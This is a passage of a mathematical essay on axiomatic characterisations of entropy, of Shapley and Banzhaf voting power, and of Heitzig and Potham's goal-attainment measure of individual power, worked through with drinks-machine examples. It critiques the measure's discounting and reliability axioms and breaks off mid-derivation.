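Rényi showed that additivity is much weaker. For every α above 0 other than 1, the quantity

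$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$$

is also symmetric, continuous and additive, and it also gives a fair coin 1 bit. It is additive because, for independent experiments, the sum of powers over all pairs is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As α approaches 1, the quantity approaches Shannon entropy.

At α = 2, the example with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has a value of log₂(18/7), or 1.36 bits, while the two-step version adds up to 1.42 bits, so grouping fails. Every member of the family gives log₂ n for n equally likely cases, but different members can rank other distributions differently. For example, a fair coin has a value of 1 bit on every member, while three events with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 have a value of 1.18 bits on Shannon entropy and 0.90 bits at α = 2.

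Additivity doesn't confine us to this family either, because a weighted average of several members is also additive. Rényi narrowed the possibilities to the family by adding a condition about averages. Shannon entropy is the average of log₂(1/pₖ), the information that event k yields when it happens. Rényi also allowed averages computed by transforming each number with a function g, taking the ordinary average, and applying the inverse of g. For a related quantity, the information gained when one distribution replaces another, he proved that additivity permits only linear and exponential g, and he conjectured the same for entropy. Csiszár credits Daróczy with proving the conjecture. Linear functions lead to Shannon entropy and exponential ones to the order-α family. *An Intrinsic Characterization of Shannon's and Rényi's Entropy* (2024) instead splits grouping into additivity and a second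 rule that involves only one distribution. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for an individual's power also leave an exponent free.

What brings Shannon entropy back without grouping? Aczél, Forte and Ng (1974), in *Why the Shannon and Hartley entropies are 'natural'*, start from four conditions:

- Symmetry: the order of the events does not matter.
- Expansibility: adding an event of probability 0 changes nothing.
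- Additivity: two independent experiments score the sum of their separate scores.
- Subadditivity: two experiments together never score more than that sum, even when they are not independent.

The only measures that satisfy the axioms have the form aH₀ + bH, where a and b are nonnegative, H is Shannon entropy, and H₀, the Hartley entropy, is the logarithm of the number of events with nonzero probability.

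Csiszár notes that every order of Rényi entropy except 0 and 1 violates subadditivity, the condition that a pair's entropy never exceeds the sum of its parts' entropies. If two lamps are each out a fifth of the time but never both at once, the possible cases have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At α = 2, the pair has an entropy of 1.18 bits, which is more than the sum of the two lamps' entropies at 0.56 bits each. Shannon entropy satisfies the condition, with 1.37 bits for the pair and 1.44 for the sum.

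Hartley entropy meets all four conditions, but it jumps when an event's probability reaches 0. An event with a probability of one in a billion adds as much as a likely one, while an event with probability 0 adds nothing. The count of reachable outcomes has the same fault. According to Csiszár, requiring continuity for two events is enough to exclude Hartley entropy and leave Shannon's. Aczél's *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (1984) gives another way, found by Forte, which is to require that subadditivity still hold when we already know the result of a third experiment. To keep Hartley entropy instead, we could require that the score depend only on which events are possible, which forces b to be 0.

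Csiszár counts proofs of this kind, which rule out any further measure with the desired properties, among the real benefits of the axiomatic approach.

### Shapley's four conditions on dividing a total

A cooperative game assigns to every group S of players a number v(S), the amount that group can secure by itself, with 0 for the empty group. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the amount that all the players secure together, and he required the division to meet four conditions. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists them by their current names.

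- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players together can secure.
- Symmetry: renaming the players renames their shares and changes nothing else.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

The proof uses especially simple games. In the unanimity game on a group T, a group secures 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. Players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets 1 divided by the size of T, or c divided by the size of T if the prize is c.

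Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games. To find them, start with the single players and give each one's game the prize they can secure alone. Then give each pair the prize that makes the total right for that pair, and continue to larger groups, correcting at each stage for what the smaller ones have already contributed. Some prizes may be negative, but we can move those terms to the other side of the equation and add there. Additivity then fixes every player's share in every game. The formula, as it stands in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* article, is

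$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

The Shapley value gives player i the average amount that player i adds when the n players join in a random order. It is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

### Two measures of voting power

In a voting game a group either wins (1) or loses (0), all the voters together win, and adding members never makes a winning group lose. You can't tell who has power from votes alone. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) describes a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes under simple majority. Any two of them win, so all three are in the same position.

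Three voters, A with 2 votes and B and C with 1 each, are deciding on a proposal that needs 3 votes. The winning groups are AB, AC and ABC. If the voters join a group one at a time in random order, A turns it from losing to winning in 4 of the 6 possible orders, those where A doesn't come first. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley value applied to voting is called the Shapley–Shubik index, and here it is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

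The Banzhaf measure counts groups instead of orders. A voter has a swing with a group of other voters if the group loses without the voter and wins with the voter. Each voter has four possible groups of others, including the empty one. A has a swing with three of them (B, C, and both), while B has a swing only with A alone, since A and C already win without B. Dividing each voter's swings by four gives an absolute Banzhaf measure of 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Napel explains it as the probability that a voter is decisive if every other voter tosses a fair coin.

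Shapley's proof doesn't carry over to voting games as it stands. The sum of two voting games is not a voting game, because all the voters together secure 2 instead of 1, so additivity never applies. The other three conditions, efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, allow several rules. For example, rescaling the Banzhaf figures to add up to 1 gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which also meet all three.

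Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) proved uniqueness for voting games alone, replacing additivity with a condition now called transfer. Take two voting games v and w, a third game in which a group wins if it wins in either v or w, and a fourth in which it wins only if it wins in both. Transfer requires a voter's power in the third and fourth games to have the same total as their power in v and w. Einy and Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* gives an equivalent form, in which the change in each voter's power when a rule change creates new winning groups depends only on which groups are new.

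In our game, a group wins if it contains A and B or if it contains A and C. By the transfer axiom, a player's power in this game equals their power in the unanimity game on AB, plus their power in the one on AC, minus their power in the one on ABC. The figures below are for A, B and C in that order.

| Game | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on AB | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
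| Unanimity on AC | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Unanimity on ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Weights 2, 1, 1 with quota 3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Both columns obey transfer, and the whole difference between them comes from the unanimity game on all three voters. Efficiency makes the voters' powers in that game add up to 1. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) keeps symmetry, the null player condition and transfer, but replaces efficiency with the condition that the voters' powers add up to the total number of swings. The unanimity game has three swings. The absolute measure divides this number by four, so the powers add up to 3/4, or 1/4 for each voter.

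The new condition is uncomfortably close to the formula it is supposed to justify, since swings are what the Banzhaf measure counts. Aczél complains that people in information theory similarly invent a measure and then characterise it by properties they took from it. Dubey and Shapley's result is better, because the condition fixes only the total, and the other conditions must still determine each voter's share. Even so, it will hardly persuade anyone who doesn't already think power is a matter of swings.

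Einy and Haimanko replace efficiency with a weaker condition, gain-loss, which requires that if a change in the rules raises one voter's power, it lowers some other voter's. Together with transfer, symmetry and the null player condition, gain-loss still allows only multiples of the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf measure violates it. If three voters move from unanimity to majority rule, each one's Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and nobody's falls, while each one's Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3. The choice between the two measures depends largely on whether one person can gain power only when another loses it.

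### Counterparts in a decision process

Each of these theorems relies on a fixed domain of cases, a rule for combining them, and a normalisation. A uniqueness theorem for an agent acting in a world would need something similar.

Choice tables form as definite a domain as lists of probabilities do. Running any two tables side by side gives another table, so an additivity condition applies to many cases, whereas it applied to few for voting games. The domain needs to include only the objects that the proof combines. Neyman showed that Shapley's conditions already fix the shares in a given game if they hold for the games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. The domain can also consist of unexpected objects. Baez, Fritz and Leinster characterise Shannon entropy through the information lost when an outcome is processed, rather than the uncertainty of a single distribution.

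Conditions are harder to apply to a formula with extra inputs. POWER takes a table and a distribution of rewards, so a condition about combined tables must specify the rewards for the combined table. For example, two machines side by side, each with two sure outcomes, have four combined outcomes. If these have independent uniform rewards, POWER is 4/5. If each combined outcome is worth the average of its two parts, POWER is 2/3, the same as for either machine alone. The two tables don't determine which choice of rewards is right.

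Shannon's grouping condition has no direct counterpart for a measure of power. In his example the weight of 1/2 is given, because chance decides whether the further draw takes place, but an agent chooses which branch to enter. If a panel first offers "tea" or "other", and "other" then offers coffee or soup, weighting the second choice by 1/2 would give 1.5 bits, less than the 1.58 bits that empowerment assigns to the same three drinks on a single panel.

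Shannon had a rule for this case as well. If a channel's signals fall into groups that noise never confuses with one another, and the groups have capacities C₁, C₂ and so on, the capacity of the whole is

$$C = \log_2 \sum_n 2^{C_n}$$

Here tea is a group with capacity 0 and "other" is a group with capacity 1, so the total is log₂(1 + 2), or 1.58 bits, as it should be. The empowerment of branches can therefore be combined without weights, but only if their outcomes don't overlap.

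The POWER of a choice cannot be calculated from the POWER of its branches alone. A machine with one button that always gives tea has a POWER of 1/2, and so does a machine with one button that gives coffee or soup at even odds. If each machine gets a second button that always gives cocoa, the first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 31/48, or about 0.65.

Transfer can also be restated for menus of sure outcomes. The scores of two overlapping menus must add up to the score of all the items on either menu plus the score of the items on both. If the score depends only on the number of items, each additional item must add the same amount, which is the step rule. Transfer therefore clashes with additivity over unrelated choices, just as the step rule clashed with the sum rule.

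It is easy to set a unit for a measure of power. Faddeev set the entropy of a fair coin at 1, and one could likewise set the power of a choice between two sure outcomes at 1. Efficiency is harder to adapt because it fixes a total to be divided, and a single agent has nobody to divide it with. Where several people share a world, one of them can gain an extra button without reducing the others' power, so the total need not be fixed. Einy and Haimanko warn that normalising each game separately may spoil comparisons between games, and a measure of power is meant to compare situations.

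The Banzhaf measure is more closely related to summed reachability. From A's point of view, the vote is a choice table with two actions and two outcomes. If the others vote by coin toss, voting yes passes the proposal with probability 3/4, and voting no always defeats it. These are A's best chances of each outcome, so A's summed reachability is 1.75. B's best chances are 1/2 and 3/4, which sum to 1.25. Subtracting 1, the score of someone whose vote makes no difference, leaves 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, their absolute Banzhaf figures. This holds in every voting game, because with two outcomes the sum of the best chances exceeds 1 by exactly the difference the vote makes to the probability of passing.

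The same calculation gives the Shapley–Shubik index if the other voters, instead of tossing fair coins, all vote yes with one common probability drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Both indices can therefore be computed from a single voter's table once the other voters' behavior is specified. Efficiency can't be expressed as a condition on one table at a time, because it compares the tables of different voters. Heitzig and Potham's axioms concern one person at a time, so they involve no total to divide among people.

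## A set of axioms that fixes a measure of individual power

Heitzig and Potham's uniqueness theorem concerns one person acting in a world. Its argument first scores how well the person could attain one particular goal, then combines the scores for all the goals the person might have. Further axioms aggregate power across people and over time, but they don't affect the measure for a single person.

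The world is modelled as a game with finitely many states that never returns to a state it has left. A goal is any set of states, and the person attains it by reaching one of them. The goal "a hot drink", for example, contains both the tea state and the coffee state. The modeller lists the goals the person might have, and every state must belong to at least one of them, a requirement called coverage. The model also specifies how everyone else behaves and what the person would do to pursue each goal, which need not be the best policy because the person can make mistakes.

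### The chance of attaining one goal

Heitzig and Potham call the score for a single goal its capability and impose six conditions on it.

- Consequentialism (C1): the capability depends only on how probable each course of events is if the person pursues the goal. The calculation averages other people's behaviour over the goals they might have.
- Zero grounding (C2): it is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
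- Upper bound (C3): it is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and below 1 otherwise, because goals can lose their relevance over time.
- Recursion (C4): until the person attains the goal or the game ends, the capability depends only on the probability distribution of the capability in the next state.
- Continuity and growth (C5): that dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- Independence (C6): if two states lead with equal probability to the same next state, the capability there does not affect which of the two ranks higher.

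Suppose two drinks machines each have a one in ten chance of a power cut, which leaves the person in the same position either way. By independence, whichever machine is better for getting tea remains better however good or bad the person's chances are after a power cut. Expected utility theory has the same condition, and its founding theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, does most of the work here. It represents any continuous ranking of lotteries that obeys independence by the expected value of some function. While the goal is still open, the capability must therefore have the form

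$$C(s) = F\big(\mathbb{E}\,[f(C(s'))]\big)$$

where s′ is the next state and f and F are continuous, strictly increasing functions. Zero grounding requires F(f(0)) = 0, and the upper bound requires F(f(1)) < 1.

The six conditions go no further. Heitzig and Potham considered stronger axioms but thought them hard to defend outside the theory of rational choice, or too complicated to state. They call it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" and take the simplest functions available, which gives

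$$C(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C(s')]$$

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The capability is then the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for the time it takes. At γ = 0.9, a drink that arrives after one step with probability 1/2 has a capability of 0.45.

Other functions satisfy the same six conditions. For example, f can square its input, and F can take the square root and multiply by γ. The same drink then has a capability of 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64. A drink that is certain to arrive has a capability of 0.9 in both versions, so they differ only in how much capability they assign to an uncertain outcome.

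### From a list of capabilities to a formula

The second stage starts with the list of capabilities, one for each possible goal, and imposes seven axioms on the number that summarises it.

| Axiom | Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goal has which | With I2 and I3, a sum over goals |
| I2 Continuity and growth | Power is continuous and rises strictly with each capability | |
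| I3 Independence | If two situations agree on one goal's capability, that capability does not affect their ranking | |
| I4 Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with capability 0 changes nothing | The same functions for every number of goals |
| I5 Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | A convex summand |
| I6 Delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by one factor leaves the ranking unchanged | A power function as summand |
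| I7 Composition additivity | In two games that do not interact, with pairs of goals as the combined goals, the scores add | A logarithm outside the sum |

Neutrality already excludes POWER. When the lucky-dip machine gained a third button that gives tea or soup at even odds, POWER rose even though no single drink became more attainable. If the goals are single drinks, a measure that satisfies neutrality must have the same value with or without the new button. If the goals also include "tea or soup", the capability for that goal rises from 1/2 to 1, so whether the button adds power depends on the list of goals.

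Independence rules out many measures that look reasonable. Suppose we add up the capabilities and then add the largest one a second time. With two goals, the list 0.9 and 0 scores 1.8, and the list 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.5. Now give both people a third goal that they can attain for sure. The scores become 2.9 and 3, so the ranking has flipped because of a goal on which the two people are equal. A theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959 shows that avoiding every flip of this kind requires a sum:

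$$I = F\Big(\sum_g f(C_g)\Big)$$

Here f and F are again continuous and strictly increasing, but they are separate from the functions in the first stage. Debreu's theorem allows different functions for different numbers of goals. The axiom on unreachable goals rules this out, because a list of two capabilities must score the same as that list with a 0 added. The axiom also fixes f(0) at 0.

The reliability axiom reverses a principle from the study of inequality. Economists who measure inequality usually accept the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett showed in 1973 that the sums that satisfy it are those with a concave summand, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. Heitzig and Potham want a transfer to count as an improvement when it goes from a goal that is hard to attain to one that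 is easier. They reverse the signs in the earlier theorem and conclude that f must be convex. If f is the square, for example, the squares of capabilities 0.4 and 0.6 sum to 0.52, while those of 0.2 and 0.8 sum to 0.68.

Delay invariance rules out many of the remaining convex functions, such as f(x) = x + x². With this function, one goal with capability 1 scores 2, and two goals with capability 0.6 score 1.92 together. If a delay halves every capability, the single goal scores 0.75 and the pair 0.78, so the ranking reverses. A known result, for which Heitzig and Potham cite Kevin Roberts, leaves only a positive power, a negative power or a logarithm. The last two are undefined at 0, and a capability can be 0, so only the positive power remains. Convexity then requires its exponent to be above 1.

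Composition additivity determines the outer function. Suppose the person plays two unrelated games at once and wants a particular result in each. If the capability for a pair of goals is the product of the two separate capabilities, the sum over all pairs is the product of the two sums. The outer function must turn this product into an addition, as the logarithm does in Shannon's and Rényi's proofs. In bits, the goal-attainment measure is

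$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

If the person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay, the measure equals log₂ k. If we ignore the discount and count each drink as a goal, the plain machine scores 1 bit and, at ζ = 2, the soup machine scores log₂(1 + 1 + 1/4), or 1.17 bits.

The reliability axiom is weaker than it looks, because it concerns capabilities, which track probabilities only through the pragmatic choice in the first stage. With the alternative capability, which squares and then takes a root, and with ζ = 2, the lucky-dip machine scores the same as the plain machine. Its four drinks each have a capability of γ/√2, so the squares add up to 2γ², as they do for two sure drinks. If f cubes instead of squaring, the lucky dip scores higher. Both versions satisfy all six conditions on capability and the reliability axiom. The preference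 for sure outcomes that the securing form requires therefore depends as much on choosing simple functions as on any axiom.

### Discounting conflicts with additivity

The last step of the proof multiplies capabilities, which is a mistake when there is a discount. Suppose there are two plain machines, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, and only the drinks count as goals. Both drinks on each machine have a capability of 0.9, so the sum of the squared capabilities is 1.62 and the power is 0.70 bits. A person who presses a button on both machines at the same time gets both drinks one step later, so each of the four pairs has a capability of 0.9, not the 0.81 used in the proof. The combined power is log₂ 3.24, or 1.70 bits, while the separate scores add up to 1.39. Heitzig and Potham's formula therefore violates their additivity axiom by 0.30 bits.

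Changing the outer function can't fix this. With the same discount and exponent, each goal that can be reached with certainty in one step adds 0.81 to the sum.

1. Suppose the game is over and the final state belongs to k goals. The sum is k. Two such games, with k and m goals attained, together have km attained pairs. By additivity and growth, the outer function must give the sum k a score proportional to log k, by the argument Shannon used for equally likely events.
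2. Suppose instead that the person has attained one goal, which they can keep, and that each of n − 1 others is one sure step away. The sum is 1 + 0.81(n − 1). Two such games, with n and m goals, together have one attained pair and nm − 1 pairs that are one step away. By the same argument, the score must be proportional to log n.
3. For n = 101 the sum in step 2 is exactly 82, and for n = 201 it is exactly 163. The outer function must therefore give 82 and 163 scores in the ratio of log 82 to log 163, and also in the ratio of log 101 to log 201. These ratios are 0.865 and 0.870.

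No function can do both, and the same conflict arises at every discount factor below 1. Since the upper bound condition requires every goal not yet attained to score below 1, the conditions of the two stages cannot all hold if we read them literally.

One repair is to apply the additivity axiom to lists of capabilities instead of games, so that scores add whenever one list consists of all the products of entries from two others. The proof then works, and the formula is again the only one that satisfies the axioms. The other is to drop the discount by setting γ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow because they look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Additivity then holds in the two-machine example, but an unattained goal can have a capability of 1, which violates the upper bound condition.

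### What the axioms leave open

Even with the repaired axiom, the modeller must choose four things.

The exponent ζ determines how many uncertain goals count as much as one sure goal. At ζ = 2, it takes four goals with a chance of 1/2 each, and as ζ approaches 1, the number needed falls towards two. The choice of ζ can therefore change which of two people ranks as more powerful. A person with two sure goals has more power than a person with five goals at 1/2 if ζ is above about 1.32, and less if it is below.

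Heitzig and Potham give three arguments for ζ = 2. The first compares extreme cases in which the goals divide the outcomes into k groups:

- If the person can bring about any group for sure, they have log₂ k bits.
- If one fixed outcome occurs whatever the person does, they have 0 bits.
- If chance picks each group with probability 1/k whatever the person does, they have (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits.

They interpret the last case as one where nature has all the power, and propose that its value should be as far below 0 as the value for full control is above it. This happens only at ζ = 2. The other two arguments for ζ = 2 are that it makes the measure's relation to empowerment especially simple and that it brings the measure close to the Rényi entropy of order 2.

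These arguments rest on symmetry and convenience, and none of them helps decide how many uncertain goals are worth one certain goal. The symmetry argument also reveals an odd feature of the measure. A person who always gets tea and a person who gets a random drink have equally little influence, yet the first scores 0 and the second scores below 0. A machine that gives some control can even score below one that gives none. Suppose each of two buttons delivers the drink on its label 70% of the time and the other drink otherwise. At ζ = 2 the sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, which gives −0.03 bits, while a machine that only serves tea scores 0. Empowerment is 0.12 bits for the two-button machine and 0 for the tea machine.

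Heitzig and Potham worry that some goals on the list are "individuated in much more variations than others", and so count several times, and that some are much broader than others. A goal so broad that the person always attains it adds 1 to the sum for every situation. By independence, this can't change the ranking of two situations, but it does change the number of bits. For example, a person with one fixed outcome has 1 bit of power instead of 0.

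Their alternative, which makes every state a goal, turns the formula into a recursion:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, \text{aiming at } s')^{\zeta}\; 2^{I(s')}$$

The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. For the plain machine at γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, which gives 1.39 bits. This version needs no list and takes less computation. However, Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals in their 2025 paper, partly because a list of them "would not behave well under world model refinements", that is, when the modeller describes the world in more detail.

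Sets of states also leave out some ordinary goals, such as "never enter the room" and "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", which depend on the whole course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include them by defining a goal as a set of histories, and they apply the discount at the first moment when success is certain. For "never enter the room", that moment comes only at the end of the period, so with γ = 0.9 and a period of ten steps, a person who is sure to stay out has a capability of only 0.35.

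**The discount factor.** A goal that can be reached with certainty in t steps contributes γ^(ζt). At γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a goal's contribution by 0.9 if ζ = 1 and by 0.81 if ζ = 2. Raising ζ to favour reliable goals therefore also favours near ones.

Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling human behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect choice. They model the imperfect choice with the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of taking an option grows exponentially with its value to the person. A parameter β sets how closely the person follows their goal. The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches the best option as β grows. The model also includes the person's beliefs about other people, and social norms enter through these beliefs. The axioms apply to whatever capabilities the model produces, so an error in the model carries over to the measure.

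### The relation to entropy and empowerment

When the person has no influence, each capability is the probability of that outcome, and the measure equals −(ζ − 1) times the Rényi entropy of order ζ. Measured power therefore falls as the outcome becomes less predictable.

A similar formula holds when the person does have influence and always makes the best choice. Ignore the discount, count each outcome as a goal, and let Z be the sum of the best chances, which is the summed reachability of the earlier sections. Dividing each best chance by Z gives a probability distribution q, and a little algebra turns the measure into

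$$I = \zeta \log_2 Z - (\zeta - 1)\,H_\zeta(q)$$

where H_ζ is the Rényi entropy. The first term rewards having many chances, and the second takes away an amount that grows as those chances become more thinly spread. The plain machine and the lucky dip both have Z = 2. At ζ = 2 the plain machine's spread costs 1 bit and the lucky dip's costs 2, so the scores are 1 bit and 0 bits. The lucky dip therefore ranks level with a machine that has a single sure drink. Shannon entropy, the member of order 1, never enters here, because the factor ζ − 1 removes the whole entropy term at that point and leaves only log₂ Z.

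Heitzig and Potham prove that, under the same assumptions and with ζ = 1, their measure is never below empowerment. Empowerment averages, over the buttons, how far each button's distribution of outcomes diverges from the overall distribution. This divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the button and its overall probability. If we measure the divergence from q instead, the average cannot fall. No button gives any outcome a probability above that outcome's best chance, which is Z times its share in q. Each divergence from q is therefore at most log₂ Z, which is the measure at ζ = 1. On the soup machine, the measure is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, and empowerment is 1.17 bits.

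For larger exponents, the lower bound is a modified empowerment, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know which button was pressed. At ζ = 2, the soup machine has a modified empowerment of 1.04 bits and a measure of 1.17, which equals its ordinary empowerment only by coincidence.

Whether the inequality holds depends on which outcomes count as goals. The machine that delivers nothing one time in ten has an empowerment of 0.9 bits. If the goals are tea and coffee, the measure at ζ = 1 is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85, so the inequality fails. If getting nothing also counts as a goal, the sum rises to 1.9 and the measure to 0.93, so the inequality holds. The inequality also fails if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower the capabilities but leave empowerment unchanged. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that a similar inequality holds for games with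 several steps.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound that limits empowerment from the other side. When people often attain their goals, an observer who sees what happened can usually tell which goal they had. The outcome must then carry information about the goal, and this information has to pass through the person's actions. Suppose there are N goals, no two of which can come true together, and each is equally likely to be the person's own. Empowerment is then at least

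$$\log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N}$$

where h(e) is the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability e. (The bound is 0 if e exceeds (N − 1)/N.) For the machine that works nine times in ten, e is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.53 bits. The result covers several steps, discounting, mistakes and every exponent from 1 upwards.

The two bounds leave a wide gap. In the random environments of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, the lower bound averaged 0.274, and the measure at ζ = 1 averaged 1.228.

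### Why a longer menu can lower power

If a person always makes the best choice, the goal-attainment measure satisfies weak monotonicity for the same reason summed reachability does. Heitzig and Potham's result about menus shows what happens when the person makes mistakes.

A menu has k options, each of which leads for sure to a different goal. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, with a value of 1 for the option that serves their goal and 0 for the rest. They pick the right option with probability

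$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

and the measure is log₂ k + ζ log₂ p_k. Adding an option raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best menu size:

$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

At β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, and among whole numbers the best size is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment measure | Empowerment |
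|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 41 | 0.16 | about 0 bits | 5.36 bits |

Under this measure, a menu of 20 options gives hardly more power than a menu of 2, and a menu of 41 gives about as much as having no choice. But a person with 20 options could do everything that a person with 6 of them can do, so the measure violates weak monotonicity. Empowerment keeps rising as options are added because it does not account for mistakes.

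The decline occurs only with both mistakes and an exponent above 1. At ζ = 1 and β = 2, power rises with every added option toward a limit of 2.89 bits. The best number of options is also sensitive to the exponent, for which the axioms give only a lower bound. With β still at 2, it is 13 at ζ = 1.5 and 3 at ζ = 3.

A long menu can plausibly overwhelm people, but the Boltzmann rule models this crudely. It gives every wrong option the same weight, so an extra wrong button always makes a mistake more likely, even if its label is clear. On the plain machine with one tea button and one coffee button, the measure is 0.63 bits at β = 2 and ζ = 2. Adding a second coffee button leaves the feasible set unchanged, but it raises the chance of getting coffee when the person wants it from 0.88 to 0.94 and lowers the chance of getting tea when they want it from 0.88 to 0.79. The measure falls to 0.58 bits.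 Two machines with the same feasible set can therefore have different scores, because the measure now depends on how many buttons lead to each drink.

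## Reliability against indifference to how outcomes are described

Adding a second coffee button lowers the goal-attainment measure only if the person makes mistakes. But even if the person never makes mistakes, the measure can change when the modeller describes the same machine's drinks in more detail.

Suppose a machine has a tea button and a coffee button, and it adds milk to half of all cups at random. A modeller who ignores the milk describes each button as having one certain outcome.

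| | tea | coffee |
|---|---|---|
| tea button | 1 | 0 |
| coffee button | 0 | 1 |

A modeller who records the milk writes down four outcomes, and each button becomes a coin toss between two of them.

| | black tea | milky tea | black coffee | milky coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea button | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee button | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Apart from the names of the columns, this is the table of the lucky-dip machine.

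### The same machine in more and more detail

The following scores come from applying each definition directly to these tables, without discounting or mistakes.

Empowerment is 1 bit in both descriptions, as it was for the plain machine and the lucky dip.

POWER with independent uniform rewards is 2/3 in the coarse description. In the finer one, each button is worth the average of two rewards. Such an average falls below x with probability F(x), which is 2x² for x up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² above that. The better of the two buttons is therefore worth, on average,

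$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - F(x)^2\big)\,dx = 1 - \tfrac{23}{60} = \tfrac{37}{60}$$

or about 0.617.

With ζ = 2 and each outcome as a goal, the sum in the goal-attainment measure is 2 under the coarse description and 1 under the finer one, so the score falls from 1 bit to 0 bits. These sums leave out the starting state, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare their measure with empowerment. Counting it as a goal already attained adds 1 to each sum, and the score still falls, from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

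The last column of the next table replaces the milk with the temperature of the cup, which the modeller records in 100 equally likely steps.

| Measure | Drink only | Drink and milk | Drink and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reachability, summed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attainable utility, if the three rewards ignore the detail | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.516 |
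| Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | −5.64 bits |
| Reachable outcomes, counted | 2 | 4 | 200 |

These changes can also reverse rankings. A tap that gives only water scores 0 bits on the goal-attainment measure. The machine with tea and coffee ranks above the tap if we ignore the milk, level with it if we record the milk, and far below it if we record the temperature. POWER never ranks the machine below the tap, because the tap has the minimum of 1/2, but it can reverse other rankings. A machine where one button always gives cola and the other gives cola or lemonade at even odds has a POWER of 7/12, or 0.583. The tea and coffee machine has more POWER than this if we record the milk and less if we record the temperature.

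### Two tables are enough for a contradiction

Suppose a measure satisfies both the securing form of reliability and chance-split invariance.

1. In the drink-only table, two actions lead with certainty to two different outcomes. In the drink-and-milk table, both actions lead to uncertain results. By the securing form, the drink-only table scores strictly higher.
2. The drink-and-milk table is the drink-only table with each drink subdivided by a detail that only chance decides. By chance-split invariance, the two tables score the same.

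No measure can do both. The proof uses no other condition, so weakening monotonicity or goal independence would not help.

The noise form leads to the same contradiction. Adding the milk and ignoring it both count as processing, so any measure that meets the noise form is also chance-split invariant. The securing form also implies that random milk doesn't add power, and it conflicts only with the second step, which merges black and milky drinks.

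One could restrict the securing form to lotteries between "really different" outcomes, as in Heitzig and Potham's comparison of two certain outcomes with two coin tosses, and so exclude the milk case. This doesn't help a formula that uses only the table, because the table doesn't record which outcomes are really different. A measure that satisfies relabelling invariance must give the milk machine and the lucky dip the same score, so if it ranks the plain machine above the lucky dip, it also ranks the drink-only table above the drink-and-milk table.

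### Why the exponent has to be 1

We can see the conflict in the goal-attainment formula. Suppose a goal has capability C, and chance splits it into m versions with probabilities w₁, …, wₘ. Its contribution to the sum changes from

$$C^{\zeta} \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{j} (w_j C)^{\zeta} = C^{\zeta}\sum_{j} w_j^{\zeta}$$

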